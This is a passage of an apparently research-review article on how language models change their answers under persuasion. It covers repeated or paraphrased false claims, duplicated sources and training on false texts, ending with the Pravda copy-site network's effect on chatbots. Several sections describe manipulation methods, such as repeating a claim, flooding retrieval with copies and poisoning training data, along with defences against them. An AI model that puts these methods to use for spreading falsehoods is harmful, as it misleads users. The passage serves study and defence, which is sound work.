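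Huang and colleagues tested simpler defences. On questions where persuasion had already worked at least once, telling GPT-4o-mini to keep its correct answers raised the share it kept from 60.1% to 95.0%, and training it on examples of resistance raised this to 98.6%. The same training raised Llama 3.3 70B's share only from 13.1% to 13.7%. The researchers checked that the trained models still answered most questions correctly before any persuasion began. This leaves a similar gap, because a model could pass that check and still refuse every true correction.

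### Arguments on contested issues

Some questions have no correct answer for a model to defend. *MILLSTONE*, by Triedman and Shmatikov, covers 107 public controversies from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website. It uses about a thousand arguments that were written by people and not designed to influence models. Five models answered questions on every issue, and four more answered questions on the ten issues where the first five disagreed most. The researchers compared the models' answers without any arguments to their answers after seeing arguments for one side only, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both sides.

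The arguments often had a large effect. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split at first on whether historic statues should come down. It favoured removal every time after reading only arguments for it, and opposed it 97.2% of the time after reading only arguments against.

A single dissenting argument could reverse a model's answer. When given only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law, Llama 3.1 405B always gave a negative verdict. Adding one argument in favour of the law reduced negative verdicts to 6.7%. For eight of the nine models, a lone argument shifted the answers by more than 50 points on at least one issue.

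To compare models, Triedman and Shmatikov gave each an open-mindedness score from 0 to 100. The score counts a change only if the model's most common answer flips, and gives the most weight to flips caused by balanced arguments. On the ten most divisive issues, Grok 3 scored highest, at 10.58, and the median was 7.60. Scores near 100 are practically impossible. A model that always answered "pro" without arguments, always switched to "con" when most of the arguments were "con", and otherwise kept its answer would score only 33.

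Arguments sometimes moved a model away from the position they supported. Llama 3.1 8B became 12.2 points more favourable to banning TikTok after reading only arguments against a ban. Models also had firm starting positions on many issues. In 38.6% of model-issue pairs, at least 95% of the answers given without arguments took the same side.

The researchers found that arguments tended to have similar effects on different models, with a median correlation of 0.72 between models from the same family and 0.51 between models from different families. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem that the same arguments persuade different models, because the researchers correlated the share of "pro" answers that followed each argument. Any two models that usually lean towards the arguments they read would show a positive correlation on that measure, even if different arguments worked best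 on each.

*MILLSTONE* also has no condition in which a passage states a position without arguing for it, so it can't show how much the arguments added. Claude Opus 4's behaviour suggests that some of the effect doesn't depend on the quality of the arguments. It declined to take a side on gun control 83.3% of the time when it was given no arguments, but its refusals disappeared when it was given arguments, even if the two sides were evenly balanced.

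## Repeating and rewording a claim

A writer can also press a claim without offering any new argument or source, by repeating it word for word, paraphrasing it, or restating it with extra details. Under Bayes' rule, copies and paraphrases by the same writer should not raise a model's confidence in the claim, and extra details should raise it only if false details are harder to supply or easier to catch.

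Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, tested all three on six models, using texts of one to three sentences. This is a different team from the one that compared newspaper style with novels. One question was how many episodes season 4 of the TV series *Chicago Fire* has. The stored answer was 23, and the contradicting sentence gave 15.

### Memory strength

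The team expected adoption to depend on how firmly a model had stored its answer, so they measured that first. ChatGPT wrote seven paraphrases of each question, the tested model answered all seven without a passage, and another model sorted the answers into groups that agreed. The memory strength of a question is the negative entropy of those groups, where entropy measures how scattered the answers are:

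memory strength = sum, over all groups, of (group's share of the answers × natural logarithm of that share)

If all seven answers agree, they form one group with a share of 1, and the memory strength is 1 × ln 1 = 0, the highest possible value. If six agree and one differs, the strength is (6/7) × ln(6/7) + (1/7) × ln(1/7) = −0.13 − 0.28 = −0.41. A split of five to two gives −0.60, and seven different answers give −1.95.

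Li and colleagues then divided the questions into four bands, the strongest running from −0.25 to 0. If one of the seven answers differs, the score falls to −0.41, so the strongest band contains only questions on which all seven agreed. The score measures only consistency, so a model that gives the same wrong name seven times scores 0.

All six models kept their stored answers more often when memory strength was higher. This probably explains much of the difference between the study's two question sets, because the models had stronger memory for Natural Questions, which covers better-known subjects, than for PopQA. When GPT-4 read one plain contradicting sentence, it kept its stored answer 50.0% of the time on Natural Questions and 13.3% on PopQA.

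Memory strength doesn't fully explain how often a model keeps its stored answer, though. ChatGPT's answers about dates were more consistent than its answers about people (−0.32 on average compared with −0.45), yet it kept its stored answer less often for dates (9.2% of questions) than for people (24.5%). One possible reason is that a wrong name often conflicts with something else the model knows, while a wrong date seldom does.

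### Copies, paraphrases and details

For the main experiment, ChatGPT stated each contradicting answer in one sentence. The researchers lengthened this text by repeating the sentence, adding paraphrases, or adding details such as the title and release date of the season's first episode. A separate classifier confirmed that each text supported the contradicting answer. The models then chose between the stored answer, the contradicting answer and "uncertain".

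Each cell gives the percentage of replies on Natural Questions that kept the stored answer, then the percentage that adopted the contradicting one. The rest were "uncertain", a category that the memorisation ratio excludes.

| Model | One sentence | Same sentence three times | Sentence and two paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50.0 / 48.0 | 17.3 / 80.9 | 11.3 / 87.3 |
| ChatGPT | 19.5 / 75.2 | 22.1 / 72.8 | 9.6 / 86.8 |
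| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.4 / 59.9 | 11.8 / 76.1 | 9.4 / 83.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7.2 / 92.8 | 6.8 / 93.2 | 3.3 / 96.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.1 / 96.9 | 2.7 / 97.2 | 1.2 / 98.6 |
| Claude 3.5 | 2.0 / 56.4 | 0.3 / 88.2 | 0.3 / 93.1 |

GPT-4 kept half its stored answers when one sentence contradicted them, 20.2% when that sentence appeared twice, and about a sixth when it appeared three times. Repetition barely affected ChatGPT, whose share of kept answers rose slightly, from 19.5% to 22.1%. Paraphrasing the sentence led both models to give up more of their stored answers.

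Claude 3.5 answered "uncertain" 41.6% of the time after one copy of the sentence and 11.5% after three, and nearly all of those lost "uncertain" replies became adoptions of the claim. Repetition mainly replaced "uncertain" replies rather than stored answers, which Claude 3.5 hardly ever gave. A reader could easily miss this effect because the paper's headline measure is the share of stored answers, which barely changed.

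The researchers tested added details on slightly fewer questions, because ChatGPT couldn't always write acceptable ones. On these questions, GPT-4 kept its stored answer 48.8% of the time when shown one plain sentence, 39.9% when shown three sentences with details, and 28.7% when shown the plain sentence and two detailed ones. They conclude that paraphrasing works better than adding details. This is true by a wide margin for GPT-4 but not for ChatGPT, where combining the plain sentence with details worked as well as three wordings (9.5% compared with 9.6%).

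### Why new wording might help

A model could conceivably treat three wordings as three reports. Nothing in the texts suggested separate sources, however, and there are duller explanations.

One explanation is that some wordings work better than others, so using three gives the writer three chances to find one that works. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, took 3,462 facts from PopQA and worded a false alternative to each in 19 ways. They tested 18 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 1 to 30 billion parameters. They counted a model as accepting the false claim only if it affirmed that claim and denied the true one.

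Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" persuaded the models more than most other forms, as did formal language, appeals to authority, and a tone suited to a small child. Hedged claims and claims attributed to somebody's brother persuaded them less. Some of this is sensible, since an authority's word is better evidence than a brother's, but the effect of the child-directed tone is hard to justify in the same way. Each claim was stated only once, so wording can matter without repetition.

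The extra sentences may also have reduced careless errors. Li and colleagues describe a case in which the text credited Michigan State University with the most Big Ten football championships. The model chose its stored answer, Ohio State, but then explained that Michigan State held the record according to the text. This reply counts as keeping the stored answer, but it looks more like a slip than resistance. If seeing the claim in three wordings prevents such slips, part of the measured effect comes from better reading rather than greater persuasion.

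The order of the options also affected the results. The main experiment always listed the stored answer first. When the researchers put the contradicting answer first, the share of stored answers that Llama 2 7B gave on PopQA after one sentence rose from 0.4% to 59.4%, a bigger change than any rewording produced. In both orders, every model still gave fewer stored answers after three wordings than after one sentence. But the paper gives no reversed results for three identical copies, so the advantage of paraphrasing over copying was shown in only one order. On Natural Questions, GPT-4 kept 17.8% of its stored answers against three wordings in the reversed order, about the same as it kept against three identical copies in the original order. For GPT-4, the effect of repeating a claim is therefore much better established than any added effect of rewording it.

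Fouilhé and colleagues avoided the problem of listed options by comparing the probabilities that a model assigned to the true and false answers. They placed a sentence such as "The capital of Poland is London" before the question one, two, four or eight times. With one copy, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model favoured the false capital in only 29% of cases, but with two copies, every Pythia model did so in 85% to 97% of cases. Four and eight copies added little because the rates were already so high.

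The Pythia models are old, and their developers never trained them to follow instructions or hold a conversation. They continue a text, and a text that has given London as the capital twice is likely to do so again. Some of them may have been responding to the name more than the claim. When the sentence denied that London was the capital, the smallest model still favoured London 97% of the time, about as often as when the sentence asserted it. For the 12-billion-parameter model, however, adding "not" cut the rate from 51% to 9%. Similar tests on current models would need a control prompt that repeats the name without asserting the claim.

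### Short texts and the case for coherence

These results suggest that models adopt short, plain passages as well as long, coherent ones. On PopQA, each of the six models adopted the contradicting answer at least 83% of the time when given a single plain sentence. GPT-4 did so 98.5% of the time when given three short sentences.

Li and colleagues took their PopQA answers from the experiments by Xie and colleagues, in which two full-length passages left GPT-4 with a memorisation ratio of 8.9%. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 three short wordings of a claim, it kept its stored answer 1.3% of the time. The prompts and the selection of questions differed, so this doesn't show that three sentences are more persuasive than two passages, but it does make it hard to argue that a claim must be long to persuade the model.

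The two studies disagree largely because of which questions they used. The newer study claims to contradict the earlier one, by Xie and colleagues, mainly because GPT-4 kept half its answers on Natural Questions, which the earlier study didn't use. On PopQA, both teams found that models mostly adopt what they read.

The coherence account holds only in a narrower form. A plain sentence has no supporting details, so none can point to a different answer, as the Washington Monument did in the sentence about London. A short text without a conflicting detail can succeed. Elaboration still matters when a full passage supports the stored answer, as Xie and colleagues found when they cut only the contradicting passage to a bare answer.

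### The illusory truth effect in people

People also believe repeated claims more than they should. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked students to rate how confident they were that each of 60 statements was true. The statements sounded plausible but were unfamiliar, for example that the capybara is the largest marsupial (it is a rodent). The students did this three times, two weeks apart, and some statements appeared in every session. Their ratings of these statements rose, whether true or false, while their ratings of the others stayed the same. Psychologists now call this the illusory truth effect.

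Ye, Attali and colleagues combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (2026). After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement gets a higher rating than about 64% of new ones. The effect is small, but it occurs even in people who know the relevant facts. It does not occur reliably for wildly implausible statements.

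The usual explanation is that a statement is easier to process the second time, and people mistake this ease, called fluency, for a sign of truth. A rival account, the referential theory, is that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the concepts in the statement, which makes the statement seem more coherent. Both accounts allow for an effect when the statement is reworded but keeps its meaning. The average effect was larger for reworded statements (0.63) than for exact copies (0.36), but only 16 of the 366 estimates involved rewording, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The difference is therefore too weakly supported to cite as a human counterpart to the advantage of paraphrase in models.

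The effect depended more clearly on what people did when they first encountered a statement. It was 0.42 when they did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting the statement was, and 0.10 when they judged its truth. Cues that a statement was false, such as feedback or an unreliable source, reversed the effect on average. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference.

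### Whether models show the effect

Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, ran the same experiment on 1,000 people and on 1,000 participants simulated by a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, one of the most advanced models at the time. They wrote 100 new statements. Each participant first rated some of them for truth, interest, importance or sentiment, then rated a second batch that included some of the same statements. GPT-3 has no memory between requests, so the second prompt listed the statements it had already rated and the ratings it gave.

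The researchers described the change in a statement's rating, on a scale from 1 to 6, with this equation:

rating after exposure = rating without exposure + offset + tilt × (rating without exposure − 3.5)

The offset is the boost for a statement rated in the middle of the scale, and the tilt is how the boost varies with the starting rating. For truth ratings, the offset was 0.26 for people and 0.54 for GPT-3, and the tilts were −0.15 and −0.18. A statement that GPT-3 would otherwise rate 2 would therefore rise to about 2.8, and one it would otherwise rate 5 would rise to about 5.3. Neither people nor GPT-3 showed this boost in ratings of interest, importance or sentiment.

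As with people, repeating a claim also did not raise GPT-3's truth rating when the first task had been to judge truth. This match is less impressive than it seems because GPT-3's earlier rating was in the prompt, so it could copy the number, while a person would have had to remember it.

In September 2026, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, used the same 100 statements on four newer models. Each model played a social media user who reacted to five short feeds of posts. One statement appeared in all five. The model then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The researchers wanted to separate the illusory truth effect from the mere exposure effect, in which familiarity improves people's opinion of a thing in general. These are the differences between the average ratings of repeated and new statements:

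| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

The four models each responded differently. The researchers attribute Gemma's result to the illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings, and Qwen's to mere exposure, because its importance ratings rose most. But three of Gemma's four ratings rose by more than half a point, so both effects may have contributed to its result. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings didn't change significantly. This is the best reason not to assume that the effect found in GPT-3 carries over to current models, though GPT-5-nano is a small model and its result is weak evidence about the largest ones.

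The study compared five exposures to a statement with none. It didn't test a single exposure, so it can't show whether the fifth exposure did more than the first. The models had also reacted to the repeated post before rating it, so a model that had shared it approvingly may have chosen a rating consistent with that reaction. The surrounding posts accounted for about as much of the variation in ratings as the statements themselves did.

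*Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) reports that five models became more willing to accept false claims about wind energy after reading texts on other subjects, which neither contained the claims nor gave evidence for them. Acceptance of true statements about wind energy didn't rise as much, and the two changes differed by 14 percentage points. If an experiment compares a repeated claim with an empty context, an apparent effect of repetition could therefore come from reading almost any text. Bouleimen and colleagues avoided this problem by having the model rate repeated and new statements in the same context.

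### Rating a statement and adopting it

None of these rating experiments tested whether repetition can displace a stored answer. Some of Griffin and colleagues' statements were about obscure matters, such as the number of arches in a Scottish aqueduct. If a model has no stored answer, there is nothing for repetition to displace. Even if it has one, a statement whose rating rises from 2 to 2.8 is still on the false side of the scale. GPT-3's ratings were also a poor guide to its knowledge, since it gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" the highest truth rating.

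Li and colleagues measured how often models adopted the sentence over a stored answer, but didn't ask the models to rate whether the sentence was true. They supplied the sentence as information for answering a question, which a model may treat as a request to use it. When Xu and colleagues had a user repeat a specific wrong answer in conversation, the repetition misled GPT-4 only 3.6% of the time, compared with 80.9% adoption after three copies in a supplied text.

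The two experiments used different questions and prompts, but a gap that large suggests the effect of repeating a sentence depends heavily on how the model treats the text containing it. GPT-4's 80.9% seems to reflect how often it followed a repeated instruction more than how often it was deceived. Whether copies can outweigh a single more credible source is a separate question, because the model then has to choose between texts.

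### Repetition during training

Repeating a claim in a prompt affects only the replies the model writes with that prompt in its context. Training on repeated copies changes the model's parameters, so it can change the answer stored in them.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the training of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on texts about 52 facts. Some texts gave the right answer and others a plausible wrong one, for example that the rubber object hockey players hit is called a ball and not a puck. The same claim appeared in the style of an encyclopedia, a news report, a forum post, a social media caption and an academic article, so the models met many wordings of it. The researchers varied the share of false texts and then asked the questions with no passage in the context:

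| Share of texts that were false | Questions answered with the false claim |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, and about 64% for the largest model |

According to the paper's abstract, the models gave the false answer more than 55% of the time when at least half of the texts were false, but its results show a rate of only about a third with an even split. Because the amount of training stayed the same, a larger share of false texts also meant fewer true ones. The table therefore shows the effect of the balance between true and false texts, not of the number of repetitions alone.

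The researchers also tested the models at intervals during training. A model's preference for the right answer often held steady for a long time and then flipped quickly. Soon after the flip, the model could justify its new answer, explaining for instance that helium has four protons. With more training it kept the false answer, but its explanations broke down into loops and fragments. Its commonsense reasoning also deteriorated badly. The training material consisted only of these 52 facts, so a falsehood made up a far larger share of it than it would of an ordinary collection of web pages. Churina and colleagues leave open how larger models would respond.

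A model can retain the gist of a claim from such training without its exact wording. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) trained models on misleading posts about arson arrests during a bushfire season. The models later mentioned such arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral posts and 3 of 36 after training on corrected ones. Most of the questions hadn't mentioned arson. The posts said there were 183 arrests, but more than half of the answers that repeated the story left that number out or gave a different one, so a search for 183 would have missed them.

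## Repeated copies compared with agreeing sources

A model that reads several documents often finds that two agree and one disagrees. Suppose two documents give 1986 as a woman's year of birth and a third gives 1987. If the model answers 1986, it may be responding to the agreement between two sources or to seeing the date twice. Only the agreement can be a good reason for the answer, because copies add no evidence. Copies are also much easier to produce than independent sources.

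Most experiments can't be used to separate the effect of repetition from the effect of agreement between sources, because each document they add is both a new source and another statement of the claim. Schuster, Gautam and Markert designed the experiments in *Whose Facts Win?* (January 2026) to separate the two.

### Invented people and invented sources

The researchers started with 373 fictional people, buildings, products and other entities, each described in a table. They changed one fact at a time to make 7,440 conflicting pairs. In one pair, the tables for Sarah Kim, a small business owner, give different birth dates, 14 August 1987 and 15 October 1986. The other eleven rows are identical. No model has a stored answer about Sarah Kim, because she doesn't exist, and writing quality can't affect which table a model believes.

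The sources were fictional too, so that no real newspaper's reputation could affect the results. They included government bodies such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, newspapers, ordinary people identified by name, and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505. The researchers tested 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The models had 3 to 72 billion parameters.

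Each model had to choose between two answers, A and B. The researchers recorded the probability it gave each letter, first with no sources named and then with a source above each table:

source preference = probability of an answer with sources named − probability of the same answer without them

If a model gives the 1987 date a probability of 50% without sources, and 60% when the registry supports it and a social media user supports 1986, its preference for the registry is 10 percentage points. Subtracting the 50% removes any leaning the model already had towards one of the dates. The researchers also ran every pair in both orders to offset any effect of position.

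The overall ranking put governments first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users, which ranked almost equally. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with a large circulation and users with many followers. The preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, so the models weren't simply responding to large numbers. This ranking isn't necessarily the right one, since a civil registry is a good authority on birth dates but not on everything.

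### Two names or two copies

For the decisive test, the researchers set the most trusted kind of source against the least trusted. The registry's table, with the 1987 date, always appeared once. At the starting point, one social media user's table with the 1986 date also appeared once. The researchers then strengthened the users' side in three ways. They gave two users a table each, named both users above a single table, or showed one user's table twice. These are the average changes in source preference, in percentage points:

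| | One table for 1986 | Two identical tables for 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| One user named | starting point | 30.0 |
| Two users named | 6.2 | 33.9 |

Naming a second user added only 6.2 points when there was one table and 3.9 when there were two, while a second copy of the table added about 30 points with one user and 28 with two. All 13 models came to favour the users' answer over the government's whenever the table appeared twice, but the models kept their preference for the government when two users shared a single table. The effect of a second name may be even smaller than these figures suggest, because the researchers averaged the sizes of the changes without regard to their direction.

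Showing the same user's table twice should have had no effect, so the 30-point change is an error. How much a second user should count is less clear. Two strangers who post the same twelve rows word for word may well have copied from each other or from a common page, so a change of four to six points might be about right. But a model should give the same answer whether the two users appear above one table or two, because the evidence is the same.

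Part of the difference may come from how prominent each change was in the prompt. A second user's name adds only a few characters to a heading, so a model could easily overlook it, while a second table is hard to miss. The models might have given more weight to a second source if the prompt had made it more prominent. This still wouldn't justify the effect of showing one user's table twice with the same name above both copies.

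The repetition effect also occurred when the repeated table had no named source, and it was even stronger when neither side had one. So the models took sources into account, but repetition usually mattered more.

### Repeated words or separate records

"Repetition" could mean that the model sees the same words again, or that it sees another document on the same side. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, separated the two by dividing up a text without repeating any of it. They presented 160 words from one document either as a single record or as four 40-word records in the same order. Most of the questions came from ConflictingQA, and they tested four small open models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral-7B.

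Dividing the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of questions. When the researchers instead merged passages from four separate sources into one record, the probability of the answer those passages supported fell by 9 to 32 points. In a further test, every prompt had six slots with identical headings, and some slots were empty, so extra headings couldn't explain the gain. Filling four slots still had more influence than filling one.

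These models apparently give some weight to the number of records. This could explain much of the result for Sarah Kim, since repeating a table also adds a record. It would also affect ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, where an article that supplies four of the retrieved blocks could outweigh an equally good article that supplies one, even if nobody has tried to manipulate the system.

### Newer models that know where reports come from

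Zhang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on newer models, using invented scenarios that describe who observed what and who passed it on. They first repeated a report, then had a second speaker pass on the same observation, and finally gave the second speaker a separate observation. Each column shows how many percentage points the model's choices moved when the researchers made that change:

| Model | Report repeated | Second speaker, same observation | Second speaker, separate observation |
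|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |

Only the last change adds evidence, and it had the largest positive effect on every model. GPT-5.4 came closest to the ideal pattern, hardly moving until the second speaker reported something new. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse, because the two changes that added no evidence moved it by 27 points in total, as much as the separate observation did. The result for GPT-6 Sol is odd, because repeating a report gives no reason to reject a claim or to accept it.

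These models did much better than the 13 in *Whose Facts Win?*, but they were also given more information. The scenarios explained how each observation led to each report, whereas the tables about Sarah Kim had only a name above them.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, made the task precise enough to have a numerical answer. A hidden fact is either 0 or 1, and two sources each issue three reports about it. Each report is right 65% of the time. The prompt gives this figure, shows which reports share a source, and describes how strongly a source's reports depend on one another. At a dependence of 0 the three reports err independently, and at 1 they always agree because they all repeat the source's single reading. The researchers calculated the correct probability for each case, then worked out how much weight a model gave to three agreeing reports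 from one source:

| Dependence | Correct weight, in independent reports | Weight given by Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 |

At full dependence, Haiku treated three copies almost as three independent reports. If the hidden fact is initially equally likely to be 0 or 1, three copies should raise the probability of the reported value to 65%, but Haiku's weight of 2.91 raises it to 86%. Two older open models were further off, with weights of 3.4 for Qwen2.5-32B and 5.5 for Gemma 3 27B. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna made the opposite mistake and often ignored the reports.

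Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol stated probabilities within a tenth of a percentage point of the correct one in all but three of 5,952 answers. So at least two current models can discount copies almost perfectly when they know how the reports depend on each other.

These two models reasoned before answering, while Haiku and Luna had reasoning switched off. Reasoning may therefore explain as much of the gap as general ability does. Haiku could still write out some working in its answer, and when a new prompt told it not to, its near-exact answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. The models in *Whose Facts Win?* could not reason first, because the researchers measured the probability of the first letter.

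Shao and colleagues also replaced the exact figures for dependence with a verbal description. Opus and Sol then matched the full calculation in only 319 and 435 of 998 cases, compared with all 998 before. Nobody could do the full calculation without the figures, so this isn't exactly a failure. But the verbal description is closer to ordinary reading, where a model at best has hints that two pages share an origin.

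### Attempts to stop models counting copies

The simplest remedy is to warn the model. Schuster and colleagues added an instruction to identify and assess the sources behind each answer, which ended with "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This weakened the effect of repetition, but only the largest Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, went back to preferring the more trusted source.

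They then trained the smallest Gemma model, with 4 billion parameters, to ignore repetition, using pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one table appeared twice. The target for both prompts was the original model's answer to the one without repetition, so the model learned to answer as if it had seen each table once. They used newspapers and named individuals as sources in training, and governments and social media users in testing, to check whether the training worked for other kinds of source.

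The researchers tested the trained model with a prompt that told it to consider credibility. In conflicts between a government table and an unattributed one, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.6 points, a reduction of 79.2%. The preference for the government table also fell, from 29.6 to 21.5 points. When the government source conflicted with a social media user, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points, and the preference for the government source rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points. Some of this improvement may come from the prompt, so the 79.2% doesn't measure the effect of training alone.

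Training of this kind could also make a model discount agreement between independent sources. The trained model responded more consistently whether two users shared one table or had a table each. But the training pairs taught it only that a second identical table adds no evidence. Two registries that each checked Sarah Kim's birth certificate might also produce identical tables, and their agreement would be good evidence.

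Shao and colleagues measured this kind of harm directly by telling models to use only the earliest report from each source. When the reports were pure copies, this instruction cut the typical error in Haiku's stated probability from about 18 percentage points to 3. When reports from the same source erred independently, it raised the error from about 12 points to 21. Opus and Sol had almost no error without the instruction, but with independent reports it raised their error to 21 points. A note explaining that copies add nothing, but that separate reports from one source may add something, did almost no harm, but it helped Haiku much less than the strict instruction did when the reports were copies.

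Another approach is to remove the copies before the model sees them. Liu and colleagues propose sorting retrieved passages by origin, deleting duplicates within each group, and giving the model one record per group that keeps any information the copies didn't share. This doesn't depend on the model following an instruction, but somebody has to sort the passages correctly. When Liu and colleagues merged four separate sources, as a sorting mistake would, the sources' influence fell by up to 32 points.

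No program can always tell copied passages from independent ones by their text alone. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) includes a short proof of a closely related point. (In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many.) Two identical reports may come from a source and its clone or from two independent sources, and a rule that uses only the reports must give the same answer in both cases. But if each report is right 65% of the time and the claim starts at even odds, the claim's probability should be 65% in the first case and about 78% in the second. Any single answer is therefore at least six percentage points off in one of the cases. To do better, a system needs information from outside the reports, such as who owns a website or where a story first appeared.

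### A network that publishes copies

Somebody who wants to spread a false claim has good reason to hide that information. The best-known example is the Pravda network, about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that look independent of one another. They do no reporting and instead republish material from Russian state media, officials and sympathetic influencers in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated their output at 3.6 million articles a year. Hardly anyone reads them directly. One of the English-language sites, for example, averaged 955 visitors a month. Researchers therefore suspect that the network's real targets are search engines and AI systems.

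Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. They asked each chatbot about 15 false claims that the Moscow-based network had spread, such as that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social media platform. They used three prompts for each claim. One asked an innocent question, one assumed the claim was true, and one deliberately tried to obtain misinformation.

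Of the 450 replies, 33.6% repeated the false claim, 48.2% refuted it and 18.2% did neither. An earlier NewsGuard audit by Sadeghi (2024) also found that about one third of replies repeated false claims from a different network of fake local news sites.

NewsGuard's March figure of 33.6% is probably higher than the rate an ordinary user would encounter, because it includes replies to prompts designed to get a false answer. NewsGuard also counted a reply as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution. In May 2025, NewsGuard's monthly audit (2025) found that chatbots failed to counter the network's claims 24% of the time. That figure also includes replies that neither repeated nor refuted the claim, and the matching figure for March is 51.8%. If the two audits used comparable claims and prompts, the improvement was therefore larger than a comparison with 33.6% suggests.

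Neither figure shows whether the number of copies mattered. NewsGuard didn't compare claims that appeared on one site with claims that appeared on a hundred, or test the chatbots with the network's pages removed from their search results. Many of the claims also circulated elsewhere, because the network copies them from other outlets. Only 56 of the 450 replies linked to the network's articles, and some of those refuted the claim. At least 95 of the roughly 151 false replies didn't link to them, although two of the chatbots never cited sources.

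### Search results and training data

A chatbot's search system could add mass-published copies to the context, where they would act like the repeated tables about Sarah Kim. Developers could also include the copies in training data, which might change the model's stored answers. NewsGuard attributes the results to both, but its evidence is mostly about retrieval. In one example, a chatbot cited an article dated 20 February 2025 for the claim that Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Trump. The audit came out two weeks later, which is almost certainly too soon for the article to have reached the chatbot through training.

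The distinction also matters for remedies. A search company can remove a website from its results today, and its chatbot will stop retrieving it, but a falsehood in a model's parameters remains until the developer changes the model. In the experiment by Churina and colleagues, the false texts that replaced stored answers made up a large share of the material the models were given about each fact. Nobody has shown that the Pravda network has reached a comparable share on any subject.

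Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed NewsGuard's conclusion. They suspected that chatbots repeat the network's claims mainly in data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources hardly cover. In April 2025 they gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, three concerned well-known falsehoods that major media had debunked, and five closely matched obscure stories on the network's sites. They ran each prompt four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, and collected 416 replies.

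Only 21 replies (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) referred to the network's sites. Most of those 34 warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to disinformation, and only four used the network's pages to support it. All 34 came from the NewsGuard prompts or the obscure ones, and none from the prompts about the three well-known falsehoods, which the network had also spread. This fits the explanation that a chatbot relies on poor pages when a search finds nothing better.

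The study is small, though, with 416 replies from only 13 prompts, and its contrast between obscure and well-known claims rests on three well-known ones. The researchers also wrote the obscure prompts to match particular articles, so a search engine would probably find those articles even if better pages existed. Their case against an effect of training relies on how rarely chatbots cited the network. But a citation shows what a chatbot retrieved, so a low rate is weak evidence about whether the network's articles influenced the model during training.

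In a data void, where no reliable page exists, a single false page has no opposition, and a hundred more copies may only improve the chance that the search system finds one. Elsewhere, copies could crowd reliable pages out of the search results or outweigh them in the context, as the second table did for Sarah Kim. The two explanations are compatible, because a network that publishes millions of articles a year will fill many voids even if none were targeted. To separate the effects, researchers would have to ask the same questions with search on and off, and vary how many of the network's pages the search returned alongside a reliable one.

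## Preference for evidence that matches stored knowledge

Sarah Kim is fictional, so no model had a stored answer that could favour one of her birth dates. Models often do have stored answers to real questions. If a search returns one passage crediting *The Cardinal* to Martin Ransohoff and another crediting it to Otto Preminger, a model that would have answered "Ransohoff" without the search may favour the passage that matches its answer. Xie and colleagues reported such a preference in 2023 and called it confirmation bias. Researchers also use that term for other behaviours, and whether this preference is a bias depends on what you compare it with.

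### Senses of "confirmation bias"

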